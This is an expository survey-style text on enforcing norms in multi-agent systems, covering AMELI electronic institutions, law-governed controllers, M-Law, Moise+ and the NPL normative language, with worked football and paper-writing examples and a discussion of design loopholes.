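A message that breaks the rules does not change the state of the institution. As d'Inverno and colleagues put it, "only what is admissible by the infrastructure may affect the environment". The check applies regardless of an agent's reasons, so the guarantee holds whether the agent is buggy, dishonest, or written by someone who misread the rules. It depends on AMELI's own components working correctly, and it does not cover anything the traders arrange through other channels.

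An electronic institution can plausibly guarantee that its staff agents fulfill their commitments, because its owner programs them, but it cannot guarantee this for visitors. Arcos and colleagues therefore claimed too much when they wrote that actions within an institution create commitments "whose fulfillment is warranted by the institution". Ceballos and colleagues, who were looking for a remedy for stalled scenes, acknowledged that the Barcelona software could not force an agent to act, move it to another scene or terminate it. In the 2012 model, too, each agent decides when to join and leave, what to say, when and to whom, and where to move.

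In the buyer-admission scene, an admitter that stops responding can keep buyers from entering or leaving. Once a buyer's request has taken the scene to W1, only the admitter's acceptance or denial leads out of it, and no arc from W1 carries a timeout. Buyers may enter in W0, W2 and W3 and leave in W2, W3 and W4. If the admitter crashes in W1, the buyer who made the request cannot leave the scene properly, and no other buyer can enter. The designer could prevent this with a timeout from W1 to W3.

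A designer has two ways to make default on a debt harder. One is to arrange the graph so that a buyer reaches an exit state only after paying. A buyer that refuses to pay then stays in the scene, but if its owner disconnects it, the seller is still unpaid. The other is to have the infrastructure make the payment, as in the cod auction, where it deducts the price from JohnDoe's credit as soon as he bids, so he has no duty to pay that he could neglect. This works only for things that the institution itself keeps, such as a credit balance.

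### Checks before an institution opens

AMELI enforces a mistaken specification as strictly as a correct one, so the Barcelona group built ISLANDER to look for mistakes. Arcos and colleagues list four checks:

- Integrity: every element that the specification refers to exists.
- Liveness: every scene is reachable for each of its roles, agents cannot get stuck anywhere in the network, and from every scene they can reach the final one.
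- Protocol correctness: within a scene, every state is reachable from the initial state, a final state is reachable from every state, and the labels on the arcs use the declared vocabulary.
- Correctness of norms: agents can reach the scenes in which they have to fulfil their obligations.

The check on norms would detect the error in a double-auction market that requires buyers to pay without giving them a way to reach the payment scene, but it cannot show that buyers who reach the scene will pay.

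Huget and colleagues, from Liverpool and Barcelona, took a more general approach with a model checker, a program that explores the possible runs of a finite system. Their tool translates an ISLANDER scene into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker from Bell Labs. For each state w it then adds the claim

□(state = w → □¬exit)

The symbol □ means "always", so the claim is that once a scene reaches w, it can never end cleanly. The designer hopes that SPIN will refute this claim for every state by finding a run that passes through that state and ends cleanly. If SPIN finds no such run for w, then either w is a dead end or no run reaches it, and both are design errors.

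In the buyer-admission scene, W4 can be reached from each of the other four states. This includes W1, because the scene moves to W2 or W3 if the admitter replies. Testing whether the scene can end therefore does not detect the problem caused by an admitter that never replies. Huget and colleagues presented their results as preliminary. They checked only the structure of scenes and used a single agent to represent all the participants.

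*Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way to check an institution's norms for contradictions by examining the dialogues its agents could hold.

d'Inverno and colleagues later assessed the limits of these checks. Programmers had to build each one into ISLANDER separately, so the set was incomplete and hard to extend, and no automatic method could prove that a finished design had all the properties that the formal model requires. A designer could still check a property by hand. Their example is a falling-price auction in which the auctioneer may enter at the start but has no state in which it may leave. This violates a condition of the model, which is that any role able to enter a scene must be able to reach a state where it can leave.

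To estimate how a market would behave with real traders, a designer could use SIMDEI, a simulator in the Barcelona group's tool set, the Electronic Institutions Integrated Development Environment (EIDE). Another tool, aBUILDER, generated the skeleton of an agent for a given role from the specification, and a programmer added the decision-making. The designer could then run the market with different mixes of buyers and sellers and revise the rules if the outcome was unexpected. A simulation can only reveal loopholes that its simulated traders exploit, so its usefulness depends on how inventive their programmers are.

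Once an institution is open, EIDE's monitoring tool displays every admitted message and every movement between scenes, as well as the inadmissible actions that agents attempt. Arcos and colleagues justified the tool by fairness, trust and accountability. People who delegate their trading to a program can see what it did, and the owner of the institution can document fraudulent behaviour. AMELI can therefore block a message that breaks the rules and record which agent tried to send it.

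### Minsky's controllers

In 2000, Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, presented a design that also puts a filter in front of every agent but has no central manager. The agents in a group share a set of rules called a law. Each agent has a controller, a trusted program that holds a copy of the law and the agent's control state, which records things like its role or budget. The agent cannot change its control state itself.

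The main example is a database whose owner wants to stop clients from overloading it. Each query uses one unit of budget, and a regulator hands out the units. When a client with a budget of 3 sends a query, its controller lowers the budget to 2 and forwards the query to the database's own controller, which delivers it. If the budget is 0, the client's controller does not forward the query. Clients can also give units to one another. The giver's controller subtracts the amount and sends a message, and the recipient's controller adds it when the message arrives. The law thus preserves the total during transfers, even though no single component tracks every client's budget.

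This works because each controller can apply the law using only the current event and its own agent's control state. A credit limit in an auction could be enforced the same way. The double auction's rule that buyers may accept only the lowest offer could not, because it depends on what all the sellers have said. For such rules, Minsky and Ungureanu reroute every message to one designated agent, which keeps the history and applies the law to all the messages. They could therefore claim that their mechanism can enforce any policy that a central coordinator can. But for rules like the lowest-offer rule, the group again has a central coordinator, the role the scene manager plays in AMELI.

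The designs also treat obligations differently. Under Minsky and Ungureanu's scheme, a law can impose an obligation with a deadline, and when the deadline passes the controller carries out whatever the law prescribes. In an extended version of the database example, a client that receives budget has to use it within 10 seconds. If it makes no query in that time, its controller sets the budget to zero and returns the unused units to the regulator, without needing the client's cooperation. Under AMELI's fulfilment rule, by comparison, the governor can only wait for the agent to act. But a controller, too, can act only on what it holds, so it could not collect a debt from an outside bank account.

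Minsky and Ungureanu estimated the relative overhead of their filter as the extra delay divided by the time an unregulated message would take. They assumed 100 milliseconds for a message over a long-distance network, 0.1 milliseconds for one between two programs on the same machine, and 1 millisecond for a controller to apply the law. If each controller runs on its agent's machine, a message needs two applications of the law and two short hops, which add 2.2 milliseconds, so the relative overhead is about 0.02. Routing the message through a central coordinator roughly doubles its travel time, so the relative overhead is about 1. The 1 millisecond was what they expected of a controller. Their experimental controllers took 3.5 milliseconds, which would raise the filter's relative overhead to only about 0.07.

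They also estimated that a central coordinator that needs 2 milliseconds per message becomes congested when the whole group sends 500 messages a second. If each of n agents has its own controller and traffic is spread evenly, the limit is 500 × n. AMELI falls between these two cases. A scene manager is a central coordinator for only one conversation, so a rush of bids in trade room 34 need not slow down trade room 50. Esteva and colleagues listed scalability among their requirements and noted that AMELI's components can run on several machines, but they reported no load measurements in the paper.

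Local controllers add little overhead but are less secure, because an owner might tamper with a controller on their own machine. Minsky and Ungureanu distinguished inadvertent violations, due to bugs or ignorance of the law, from malicious ones, and the 2000 paper dealt with the inadvertent kind. Against malicious agents they recommended certified controllers that a trusted authority runs elsewhere on the network, with digital signatures on the messages between them. Each message then makes three long journeys instead of one, which raises the relative overhead to about 2, twice that of an uncongested central coordinator. Agents can reduce this overhead by sharing a controller.

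In either mode, a controller attaches to every message a hash of its law, a short code computed from the law's text. The receiving controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law. This detects a controller working from a different law, provided the controllers are honest.

Neither system forces anyone to take part. But Minsky and Ungureanu observed that agents must accept a law if a service they need accepts only messages sent under it, as when the database answers no other queries. Similarly, traders who want an auction house's fish must accept its rules. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distribted Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) later extended the idea to a whole distributed system, with decentralised control over the messages among its components and between them and the outside. The control is still independent of the components' code.

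Paes, Carvalho and colleagues, most of whom worked in Rio de Janeiro, described a third design, M-Law, in *Enhancing the Environment with a Law-Governed Service for Monitoring and Enforcing Behavior* (2007). Like the Barcelona system, it organises interaction into scenes with protocols, and a pool of mediators intercepts messages and blocks those that do not comply. Its norms are more explicit than AMELI's. A designer can write obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and specify which events switch each one on and off.

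The group tried this on a supply-chain trading contest in which manufacturers ask suppliers for quotations. The contest's rules limit how many requests an agent may send each day. M-Law expresses this limit as a permission with a counter. The permission lapses when the agent reaches the limit, and a clock event resets the counter the next day. M-Law can also apply consequences, which AMELI's norms do not include. Paes and colleagues give the example of a prohibition that bars an agent from future scenes if it does not pay its debts. A buyer like BIGWire could still keep the 180 euros, but it would lose access to the market.

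## The Moise organisation model and its first middleware

AMELI, Minsky's controllers and M-Law all regulate messages. Moise+ is instead meant for agents that share a task and need to know which part of it is theirs. A designer describes the organisation in an organisational specification, an XML file with three parts. The structural part defines roles and groups. The functional part breaks collective goals into smaller ones, and the deontic part states which roles may or must work on which goals.

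In 2005, Hübner and colleagues used a football team as an example to explain the model. In *Moise tutorial* (2010), Hübner, Sichman and Boissier filled the team's roles with players from the Brazilian side that won the 2002 World Cup.

### Roles, groups and links

The team has two sub-groups. The defence must have exactly one goalkeeper and three backs, and the attack must have exactly five midfielders and two attackers. The team as a whole must have one or two coaches and exactly one leader. A group is "well formed" when it has the right number of agents in every role and its sub-groups are well formed too. No agent can take the leader role in the team group itself, but both sub-groups allow a leader without requiring one, so the leader must belong to the defence or the attack. The designer doesn't have to decide which.

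Roles can inherit from other roles. A goalkeeper is a kind of back and a back is a kind of player, so whatever holds for players holds for goalkeepers. An agent may take two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible. The agent Cafu can be both leader and midfielder because the attack group allows that pair.

The designer also links roles to each other. An acquaintance link allows an agent to know who plays the other role, a communication link allows it to send them messages, and an authority link allows it to control them. An authority link implies a communication link, which in turn implies an acquaintance link. The coach has authority over every player, but the goalkeeper has authority only over the backs in his own group.

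### A rehearsed attack

The functional part consists of schemes, which are trees of collective goals. The team's "side attack" has this plan:

- score = get the ball, take positions, pass to the midfielder, run to the back line, kick the ball into the goal area, shoot
- take positions = advance ‖ wait in midfield ‖ wait in the opponent's goal area

The commas stand for a sequence and the sign ‖ for goals that agents may pursue in parallel. A third operator, |, means that exactly one of the goals is chosen. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) used it for a pass to either the left or the right midfielder. In that version of the model, a plan can also carry a success rate, for example 0.85, which the system updates with experience.

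A mission is a set of goals that one agent commits to. The side attack has three missions, and each includes the overall goal of scoring.

| Mission | Goals | Role | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Get the ball, advance, pass to the agent with m2 | Back | Permission |
| m2 | Wait in midfield, run to the back line, kick the ball into the goal area | Midfielder | Obligation |
| m3 | Wait in the opponent's goal area, shoot | Attacker | Obligation |

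The last two columns are the deontic part. An obligation includes a permission, and in the 2002 model either could be limited to certain periods, such as Sundays from 14:00 to 16:00. Once an agent starts a side attack, midfielders and attackers have to join in. Hübner and colleagues pointed out that the right to start a scheme therefore gives an agent a kind of power over others.

The model describes both structure and functioning because members of an organisation that has only plans have no guidance when none of the plans can work, while members of one that has only roles must work out a new plan every time they want to act together. Only the norms connect the two parts, so a coach can drop a rehearsed attack without redefining what a midfielder is. The 2002 paper hypothesised that combining the two makes a group more effective, and illustrated this with the football team but did not test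 it.

### Taking a role and a mission

S-Moise+, the first middleware for the model, has two main components. The OrgManager is a special agent that holds the state of the organisation: the groups, the running schemes, who plays which role, who has committed to which mission, and whether each goal is unsatisfied, satisfied or impossible. The OrgBox is the interface through which each agent sends requests to the OrgManager and messages to other agents. Hübner and colleagues note that the OrgBox closely resembles AMELI's governor.

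When an agent asks for a role in a group, the OrgManager checks four preconditions:

1. The group's specification includes the role.
2. The group has not exceeded its maximum number of players for the role.
3. The role is compatible with every role the agent already has in this group.
4. It is also compatible with the agent's roles in other groups.

The tutorial has a simulator in which readers can trigger the errors. Marcos is the goalkeeper, and the defence has its three backs. Edmilson, one of the backs, asks to be goalkeeper, and the simulator rejects the request because the position is taken. Marcos then gives up the role, which the simulator allows even though the defence is no longer well formed. When Edmilson asks again, the simulator rejects the request because the roles of back and goalkeeper are incompatible.

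Since no filter can block an omission, the software cannot make anybody keep goal. It can only record that the minimum is not met.

To commit to a mission, an agent must play a role in a group responsible for the scheme, that role must permit or oblige it to commit to the mission, and the scheme must still be running. In the tutorial, Roberto Carlos, a midfielder, becomes obliged to commit to m2 as soon as the user makes his group responsible for the side attack. He commits to m2, Ronaldo to m3 and Lucio to m1. Rivaldo, an attacker, then tries to commit to m1 and fails because his role does not permit it. Marcos has permission because his role is a kind of back, but he also fails because only one agent can commit to m1 and Lucio already has.

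The rule for obligations changed between 2005 and 2010. The 2005 algorithm lists mission m2 as an obligation for all five midfielders, even after one of them has committed to it. In the 2010 tutorial, the obligation holds only while too few agents have committed to the mission.

### Which goal comes next

After committing, an agent needs to know which of its goals it may pursue now. The OrgManager works this out from the tree:

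1. If the goal is the root of the scheme, the agent may pursue it.
2. If the goal follows another goal in a sequence, the agent may pursue it only once that other goal is satisfied.
3. In all other cases, the OrgManager asks the same question about the parent goal.

Suppose Lucio has just reported that he has the ball. Roberto Carlos's first goal, to wait in midfield, is one of three parallel goals, so the OrgManager moves up to their parent, "take positions". That goal follows "get the ball", which is satisfied, so he may go ahead. His next goal, to run to the back line, follows Lucio's pass, which hasn't happened, so he may not pursue it yet. Step 3 also applies to goals joined by a choice, so the algorithm permits both the left and the right pass, and the agents have to choose one themselves.

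The tutorial's version also requires that the scheme be well formed and that some agent have committed to the goal. If no attacker commits to mission m3, nobody is allowed even to get the ball.

When a goal becomes available, the OrgManager informs the agents committed to it, so their programmers do not have to write messages to synchronise the play. This helps agents that are willing to cooperate, but if Roberto Carlos sets off for the back line too early, S-Moise+ cannot stop him, because he can run without sending a request to the OrgManager.

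The OrgManager also depends on what agents report. According to the 2005 paper's table of events, an agent can mark a goal as satisfied as long as it has committed to a mission containing that goal. In the tutorial's second example, three agents are meant to write a paper. One agent's plan for the conclusion prints "Writing conclusion!" and reports the goal as satisfied, and the scheme runs to its end although no agent has written any text. The printed line is a placeholder for real work, but a careless or dishonest agent could also report a goal as satisfied without doing the work.

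### What S-Moise+ could refuse

The first four rows of this table are the constraints that Hübner and colleagues say the OrgManager ensures. The other rows follow from their description of the software.

| Rule | What S-Moise+ did |
|---|---|
| No role has more players than its maximum | Refused the extra player |
| An agent holds only compatible roles | Refused the second role |
| An agent takes only missions its roles permit or oblige it to take | Refused the commitment |
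| Agents create only the groups, schemes and roles in the specification | Refused the request |
| An agent sends messages only along communication links | The OrgBox blocked other messages |
| Every role has its minimum number of players | Recorded that the group was not well formed |
| An agent takes the missions it is obliged to take | Informed the agent of its obligation |
| An agent achieves the goals of its missions | Recorded what the agent reported |
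| An agent obeys those with authority over it | Nothing |

In 2005, the detection of violated obligations and a system of sanctions were still future work. Yet in slides from that year, Hübner and colleagues listed "goals satisfaction" among the constraints that S-Moise+ ensures. They must have meant keeping track of goals, since they also called for sanctions against agents that do not achieve them.

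An agent could evade the rule on messages, because it could bypass its OrgBox and write to the OrgManager directly in a standard message language. Hübner and colleagues acknowledged that such an agent has direct access to the communication layer, so the software can no longer guarantee that it contacts only the agents it has links to. The four constraints in the first rows should still hold, because the OrgManager decides on every request. AMELI prevents this kind of evasion by giving visitors no channel except their governor.

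Authority was the only element of the specification that the developers of S-Moise+ said they did not ensure. They thought ensuring it would probably require changes to the agents' reasoning. Middleware can deliver the coach's order to move forward, but the player decides whether to obey, and S-Moise+ had no access to that decision. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reuses Moise+ to constrain agents that learn by trial and error. Its minimal framework keeps roles, missions, permissions and obligations but omits the links.

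An agent can formally leave the organisation only when it has no roles or missions, and it can finish a mission only when every goal in it is satisfied or declared impossible. An agent that wants to leave can declare its remaining goals impossible. If it disconnects instead, it leaves its teammates waiting.

### Tasks, conversations and a single manager

Moise+ regulates who does which part of a joint task, while a scene in an electronic institution regulates which message may come next. A designer could use Moise+ to require that a market have a trade manager and two buyers, but could not express the rule that a buyer may accept only the lowest offer. A scene could enforce that rule, but it has no tree of shared goals from which to tell a midfielder when to run to the back line. Hübner and colleagues regarded S-Moise+ and AMELI as complementary and credited AMELI with good support for protocols,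 which S-Moise+ lacked.

An obvious objection to S-Moise+ is that one agent, the OrgManager, manages the whole organisation, whereas AMELI gives each conversation its own scene manager. Requests from every group and scheme go to the OrgManager, so its load grows with the organisation. The load is fairly light for a football team, because players send ordinary messages to one another without involving the OrgManager. One side attack requires three commitments and reports on eight individual goals, however much the players talk.

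Failure is a bigger concern than load. If the OrgManager crashes, nobody can take a role, and Roberto Carlos never learns that the pass is complete. The 2005 paper reported no tests of either. The tutorial describes the S-Moise+ tools as outdated and refers readers to a newer platform, which distributes the OrgManager's work among shared artifacts.

### Changing the organisation while it runs

Since S-Moise+ reads the specification at run time, agents can change it without anyone reprogramming them. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2004), in *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation*, start from a minimal condition for being well organised:

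E ∩ S ∩ F ∩ P ≠ ∅

E is everything the agents can do in their current environment, S is what the roles and links allow, F is what the plans cover, and P is the behaviour that achieves the purpose. The condition requires that at least one behaviour in P is also possible, allowed and covered by a plan. Reorganisation can help if the roles confine all players to their own half, but not if the pitch is under water.

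Reorganisation in Moise+ consists of monitoring, design, selection and implementation, and is itself described as a Moise+ group with its own scheme. A monitor decides when a change is needed. Outside experts must then propose new designs, and ordinary members may also do so. A selector chooses one proposal, the OrgManager carries it out, and a historian records every change. Each proposal is a "plan of changes", an ordered list of steps such as adding a role or removing a mission. Because the steps are ordered, the designer has to decide whether to add a new role before removing the old one.

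The authors tried this on a simulated team of football robots. A match lasted 120,000 simulation steps, and the monitor started a reorganisation every 24,000, which made five per match. Nine designer agents each had a standing proposal, for example to enlarge the players' areas or to switch to one back, one midfielder and three attackers. The selector learned which proposal to accept through Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards:

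Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the score and the number of the reorganisation (first to fifth), and a is the choice, either one of the nine proposals or no change. The reward r is goals scored minus goals conceded after the choice. Q(s, a) is the selector's estimate of how good choice a is in situation s. After each choice, the selector moves this estimate towards the reward plus γ = 0.9 times the estimated value of the best next choice. The learning rate α, initially 0.2, sets how far the estimate moves.

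The selector took about 480 matches, or 2,400 reorganisations, to learn a good sequence. The experiment shows that a team can change its roles and plans in the middle of a match and learn which changes help. It is weak evidence that a team can adapt to new circumstances, because the opponent was the same in every match and the monitor followed a timetable instead of looking for problems.

The paper also raises the question of what an agent should do when a reorganisation removes its role, and what happens to the commitments it made in that role. In 2004 the authors knew of no work on this. The plan of changes, which they considered a solution to the implementation problem, only puts the changes in order. It doesn't determine whether an agent that loses its midfielder role, for example, must still finish a run it had committed to.

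### Institutions that adjust their own rules

The Barcelona researchers faced a similar problem in markets. In *Formalising Situatedness and Adaptation in Electronic Institutions*, Campos, López-Sánchez and colleagues observed that existing electronic institutions could not deal with changes in their agents' behaviour. For example, an institution might set a fine that deters today's traders but not next month's.

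Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2007), in *Towards Self-configuration in Autonomic Electronic Institutions*, give the institution explicit goals and a function that revises its norms:

δ : N × G × V → N

The function δ produces new norms from the current norms N, the goals G and a set of measured values V. In practice it adjusts numbers within the norms, such as penalties. The test case is a junction of two roads without signs or traffic lights. Each car has a stock of points and loses some for every offence, and the institution expels cars with none left. The institution's goals are upper limits on collisions, crashed cars, offences and blocked cars.

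The institution uses an evolutionary search to find suitable penalties. It simulates the same population of cars under many sets of penalties, scores each set against the goals, and recombines and mutates the sets to produce the next candidates. This removes the need to guess how unfamiliar drivers reason about a fine, but the simulated population has to resemble the real one. Bou and colleagues also assume that the authority detects every offence. They described their results as preliminary.

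*Engineering Autonomic Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Rosell, 2008) extends AMELI so that an institution can change its conventions at run time. Its example is an electricity market modelled on the Spanish one. A system operator watches for power deficits, overproduction and prices outside a reasonable range (roughly 30 to 70 euros per megawatt-hour on a winter working day), and adapts the market's rules when necessary. The changes may affect the norms and the network of scenes, but not the roles, the vocabulary or the message language.

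Only staff agents such as the system operator may change the rules. In Moise+, by contrast, any member may propose a reorganisation. Members of a football team all want to win, so their proposals are likely to be sincere. Electricity producers benefit from higher prices, so a market that let them redesign its rules would give them a way to raise prices.

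## Organisational artifacts and norms written as programs

In S-Moise+, agents could propose changes, but only the OrgManager ran the organisation. A footballer could ask for a role, for example, but had no say in whether a teammate had broken a rule or what should happen next. Kitio, Boissier and colleagues (2008) gave agents more control in *Organisational artifacts and agents for open multi-agent organisations: "giving the power back to the ..."*. Their platform, ORA4MAS (Organisational Artifacts for Multi-Agent Systems), divides the OrgManager's work among shared objects that agents can observe and operate, and leaves matters of judgement to agents.

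In *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations*, Boissier and Hübner (2009) criticise earlier platforms for making the organisation a separate layer of software beneath the application, with agents only as its users. They claim that all these platforms, including AMELI and S-Moise+, remove the agents' autonomy. This is an exaggeration for S-Moise+, because its agents could neglect their obligations without any consequence.

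### One board for each group and scheme

An artifact has operations that agents can trigger and properties that they can read, much as a ticket machine has buttons and a display. Designers can also link artifacts, so that a change in one updates another. ORA4MAS has five kinds, all called boards:

| Board | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| OrgBoard | One per organisation | Displays the specification and a list of the other boards |
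| GroupBoard | One per group | Accepts or refuses requests for roles |
| SchemeBoard | One per running scheme | Accepts or refuses commitments to missions, and tracks goals |
| NormativeBoard | One for each SchemeBoard to report to | Displays which norms agents have fulfilled |
| ReputationBoard | One or more | Displays scores for each agent's conduct |

The Brazilian football team would have one OrgBoard, three GroupBoards (for the team, the defence and the attack) and a new SchemeBoard for every side attack. To ask to be goalkeeper, Edmilson would trigger the "adopt role" operation on the defence's GroupBoard, which makes much the same checks as the OrgManager did.

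With separate boards, a rush of requests to join the attack should not delay the defence, though Boissier and Hübner argued this from the design and gave no measurements. A drawback of dividing the records is that each GroupBoard lists only its own members, so the OrgBoard compiles a complete list only on request.

A SchemeBoard first accepts commitments to missions. Once enough agents have committed, they can pursue the goals. The scheme can end when they have achieved the main goal. Each goal starts as "waiting". The board changes it to "possible" when the agents have achieved the goals before it, and an agent changes it to "achieved". Like S-Moise+, ORA4MAS therefore has the weakness of relying on an agent's own report that it has done the work.

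Unlike S-Moise+, the 2009 boards let an agent abandon a mission or role at any time. Boissier and Hübner thought that leaving early should count as a violation, with an agent deciding the sanction.

### Who judges a violation

In ORA4MAS, the NormativeBoard detects and displays that an agent has not done what a norm requires. Another agent, which Boissier and Hübner call an organisational agent, then decides whether this counts as a violation and whether it deserves a sanction. They divided enforcement this way because a program can detect a missed deadline without making any decision, whereas the later steps need deliberation. An organisational agent may be a specialist, such as a manager that watches one scheme, or an ordinary member with an additional task.

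The agents thus gained some discretion. They can excuse a writer whose computer broke down, though they cannot overrule a board that blocks a second goalkeeper. Hübner, Boissier and colleagues (2010), in *Instrumenting multi-agent organisations with organisational artifacts and agents*, wanted application agents to help monitor, define and adapt the organisation.

A sanction now depends on an agent that may fail to act. The organisational agent has to read the board, decide to do something and then do it. It may have crashed, be busy with its own goals or be on good terms with the offender. A designer who lets ordinary members do this work can no longer assume, as Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum did, that the enforcer is flawless.

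This side of the platform was also the least developed. In 2009 Boissier and Hübner had no general design for an organisational agent. They left to future work a second organisation, above the first, whose roles would determine which agents could use the boards to manage the first.

### Norms as conditions with consequences

The Moise researchers programmed the first boards in Java. Their model was still changing, and every experiment with the meaning of a role or a mission required them to rewrite the code. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010), in *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures*, replaced most of it with a small language for norms, the Normative Programming Language (NPL). A program in NPL contains facts, rules for deriving further facts, and norms of the form

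norm id : φ → ψ

The formula φ is the activation condition, and ψ is what follows when φ is true. There are only two kinds of consequence:

- fail(r) regiments the norm. The board refuses any operation that would make φ true, and r records the reason.
- obligation(a, r, g, d) obliges agent a to bring about the state g before the deadline d. The reason r includes the name of the norm that created the obligation.

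Designers can express the other normative concepts using fail and obligation. They don't need to write permissions, because agents may do anything that no norm rules out. A prohibition becomes either a fail or an obligation on another agent to deal with the violation. To enforce a six-page limit, for example, a designer can make the submission of a longer paper fail, or oblige the conference chair to decide whether to accept it. The second option would suit a dispute over whether an appendix counts towards the limit. A sanction is an obligation on the agent that has to apply it. The programmer must make sure that the norms in a program do not contradict one another, because NPL assumes they don't.

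A board with an NPL interpreter handles each request as follows:

1. An agent triggers an operation, such as committing to a mission.
2. The board saves a copy of its current state and carries out the operation.
3. The interpreter applies the program to the new state.
4. If a norm produces a fail, the board restores the saved copy and tells the agent that the operation failed. Otherwise, the board updates the obligations it displays.

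This is the roll-back that Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre proposed. The board can use it for every operation, since operations on the board change only records. Agents must not trigger operations on a board at the same time, since restoring the copy could also erase another agent's valid request.

NPL tests the state that results from an operation, so a fail norm that is too broad can make a board refuse every operation. Suppose a designer writes that the system fails whenever an obligation has gone unfulfilled. When a deadline is missed, the condition becomes true without any agent having acted, and it stays true after every later operation. The board therefore refuses them all, even those of agents who have done nothing wrong. The designer should instead specify what the norm is meant to block, such as closing the scheme while an obligation is unfulfilled. Hübner and colleagues noted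 that norms can refer to the state of obligations, but added that the feature needed further experiments.

### The life of an obligation

Every obligation in NPL has a deadline, so the interpreter, unlike AMELI's governors, can recognise default.

| State | When an obligation enters it |
|---|---|
| Active | The norm's condition becomes true |
| Fulfilled | The agent reaches the goal by the deadline |
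| Unfulfilled | The deadline passes before the agent reaches the goal |
| Inactive | The norm's condition stops being true while the obligation is active |

Hübner and colleagues define the language formally with six rules. Two deal with failure and recovery, one creates obligations, and three move an active obligation to another state.

The rule for creating obligations treats two obligations as the same if they have the same agent, reason and goal, even if their deadlines differ. The interpreter does not create an obligation if the same one already exists, unless the existing one has become inactive. Without this restriction, a norm whose condition stayed true would produce a new obligation each time the interpreter ran.

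The exception for inactive obligations creates a loophole. An agent that is about to miss a deadline can give up its role, which makes the norm's condition false and the obligation inactive. If it then takes the role again, the formal rule gives it a new obligation with a full deadline. The paper's algorithm for the interpreter instead reactivates the old obligation, apparently with its old deadline, which would close the loophole. A norm that makes leaving a role fail while the agent has obligations to meet would also close it.

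### Translating a Moise specification

Designers describe the organisation in Moise, and a translator converts the description into NPL programs, one for each type of group and scheme, so designers don't have to write NPL. Each board runs the program for its type. Agents read only the Moise version. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini gave the translation rules in a companion paper, *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations* (2010). Its example is a group of agents that write a paper together, with one editor and several writers.

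The translator turns the numbers in the specification into facts, for example that between one and five agents may commit to the mission of writing the paper's content. It also adds rules that define terms, such as the rule that a scheme is "well formed" if each mission either has an allowed number of agents or is already complete. While the scheme runs, the board adds facts about which agents play which roles, which missions they have committed to and which goals they have achieved.

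Every scheme's program contains the same norm about goals. In simplified notation, it is

committed(A, M) ∧ goal(M, G, D) ∧ well_formed ∧ ready(G) → obligation(A, ngoal, achieved(G), now + D)

If agent A has committed to mission M, M includes goal G, the scheme is well formed (every mission has enough members) and the earlier goals are complete, A must achieve G within time D. This rule defines what a commitment means in Moise. A designer who wants agents to start work before every mission is filled can remove the "well_formed" condition from the translation without changing any Java code.

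Other norms protect limits in the specification. If too many agents commit to a mission, the translator by default makes the excess commitment fail. If the designer has written a norm for that case, the excess commitment succeeds and the translator produces an obligation on the editor. The designer can switch one rule between blocking and punishing without changing the others. Similarly, a translator option determines whether a commitment that an agent's role does not permit fails or only obliges the editor to respond.

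An agent may leave a mission early unless the designer includes a norm that makes the attempt fail. The companion paper states that an agent who leaves becomes obliged to commit again. The formal rules in the first paper do not support this, because the agent's earlier obligation to commit is still recorded as fulfilled, which stops the interpreter from creating another. A writer could therefore commit and leave an hour later with nothing unfulfilled on its record, since its obligation to write the sections becomes inactive when it leaves. A designer who cares about finished work should include the optional norm.

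Hübner and colleagues left proving the translation correct for future work. They also returned to the problem of the midfielder whose role disappears in a reorganisation. A new specification means a new NPL program, which is easy to load into a board. But only some of the obligations created by the old program should remain in force, and in 2010 the researchers had no method for deciding which. *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations* (Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, 2011) reported an improved infrastructure for Moise built with NPL.

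### A missed deadline in the paper-writing group

The specification for the paper-writing group contains six norms:

| Norm | Condition | Who | Mission | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | None | Editor may take | mMan, managing the paper | None |
| n2 | None | Writers must take | mCol, writing the content | 1 day |
| n3 | None | Writers must take | mBib, collecting the references | 1 day |
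| n4 | Somebody violates n2 | Editor must take | ms, sanctioning | 3 hours |
| n5 | Somebody fulfils n3 | Editor must take | mr, rewarding | 3 hours |
| n6 | Too many agents in a mission | Editor must take | ms, sanctioning | 1 hour |

The translator turns n2 into a norm that applies to each writer while fewer than five agents have committed to mCol and the mission is not yet complete. This is stricter than the version in Boissier and Hübner's 2009 paper, where the obligation ended once the mission had its minimum number of agents, so one writer's commitment would have released all the others.

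In the MOISE documentation, Bob is the editor and Alice and Carol are the writers. Suppose their group becomes responsible for a paper at 09:00 on Monday and Carol never responds.

| Time | Hour | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 0 | The scheme starts and Bob takes mMan | Alice and Carol must each take mCol and mBib by 09:00 on Tuesday |
| Monday 10:00 | 1 | Alice takes mBib | Alice has fulfilled n3. Carol's obligation to take mBib becomes inactive, because only one agent may have it. Bob must take mr by 13:00 |
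| Monday 11:00 | 2 | Alice takes mCol | Alice has fulfilled n2. Carol's obligation stays active, because mCol has room for four more agents |
| Monday 12:00 | 3 | Bob takes mr | Bob has fulfilled n5 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | 24 | Carol's time runs out | Her obligation becomes unfulfilled. Bob must take ms by 12:00 |
| Tuesday 12:00 | 27 | Bob's time runs out | If he has not taken ms, his obligation becomes unfulfilled |

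If Carol takes mCol at 10:00 on Tuesday, the board accepts her commitment, but the obligation she missed stays unfulfilled because only active obligations can be fulfilled. Bob still has to take the sanctioning mission. If Alice had finished the content alone on Monday evening, the mission would have been complete and Carol's obligation would have become inactive, so Carol would have broken no rule despite doing no work.

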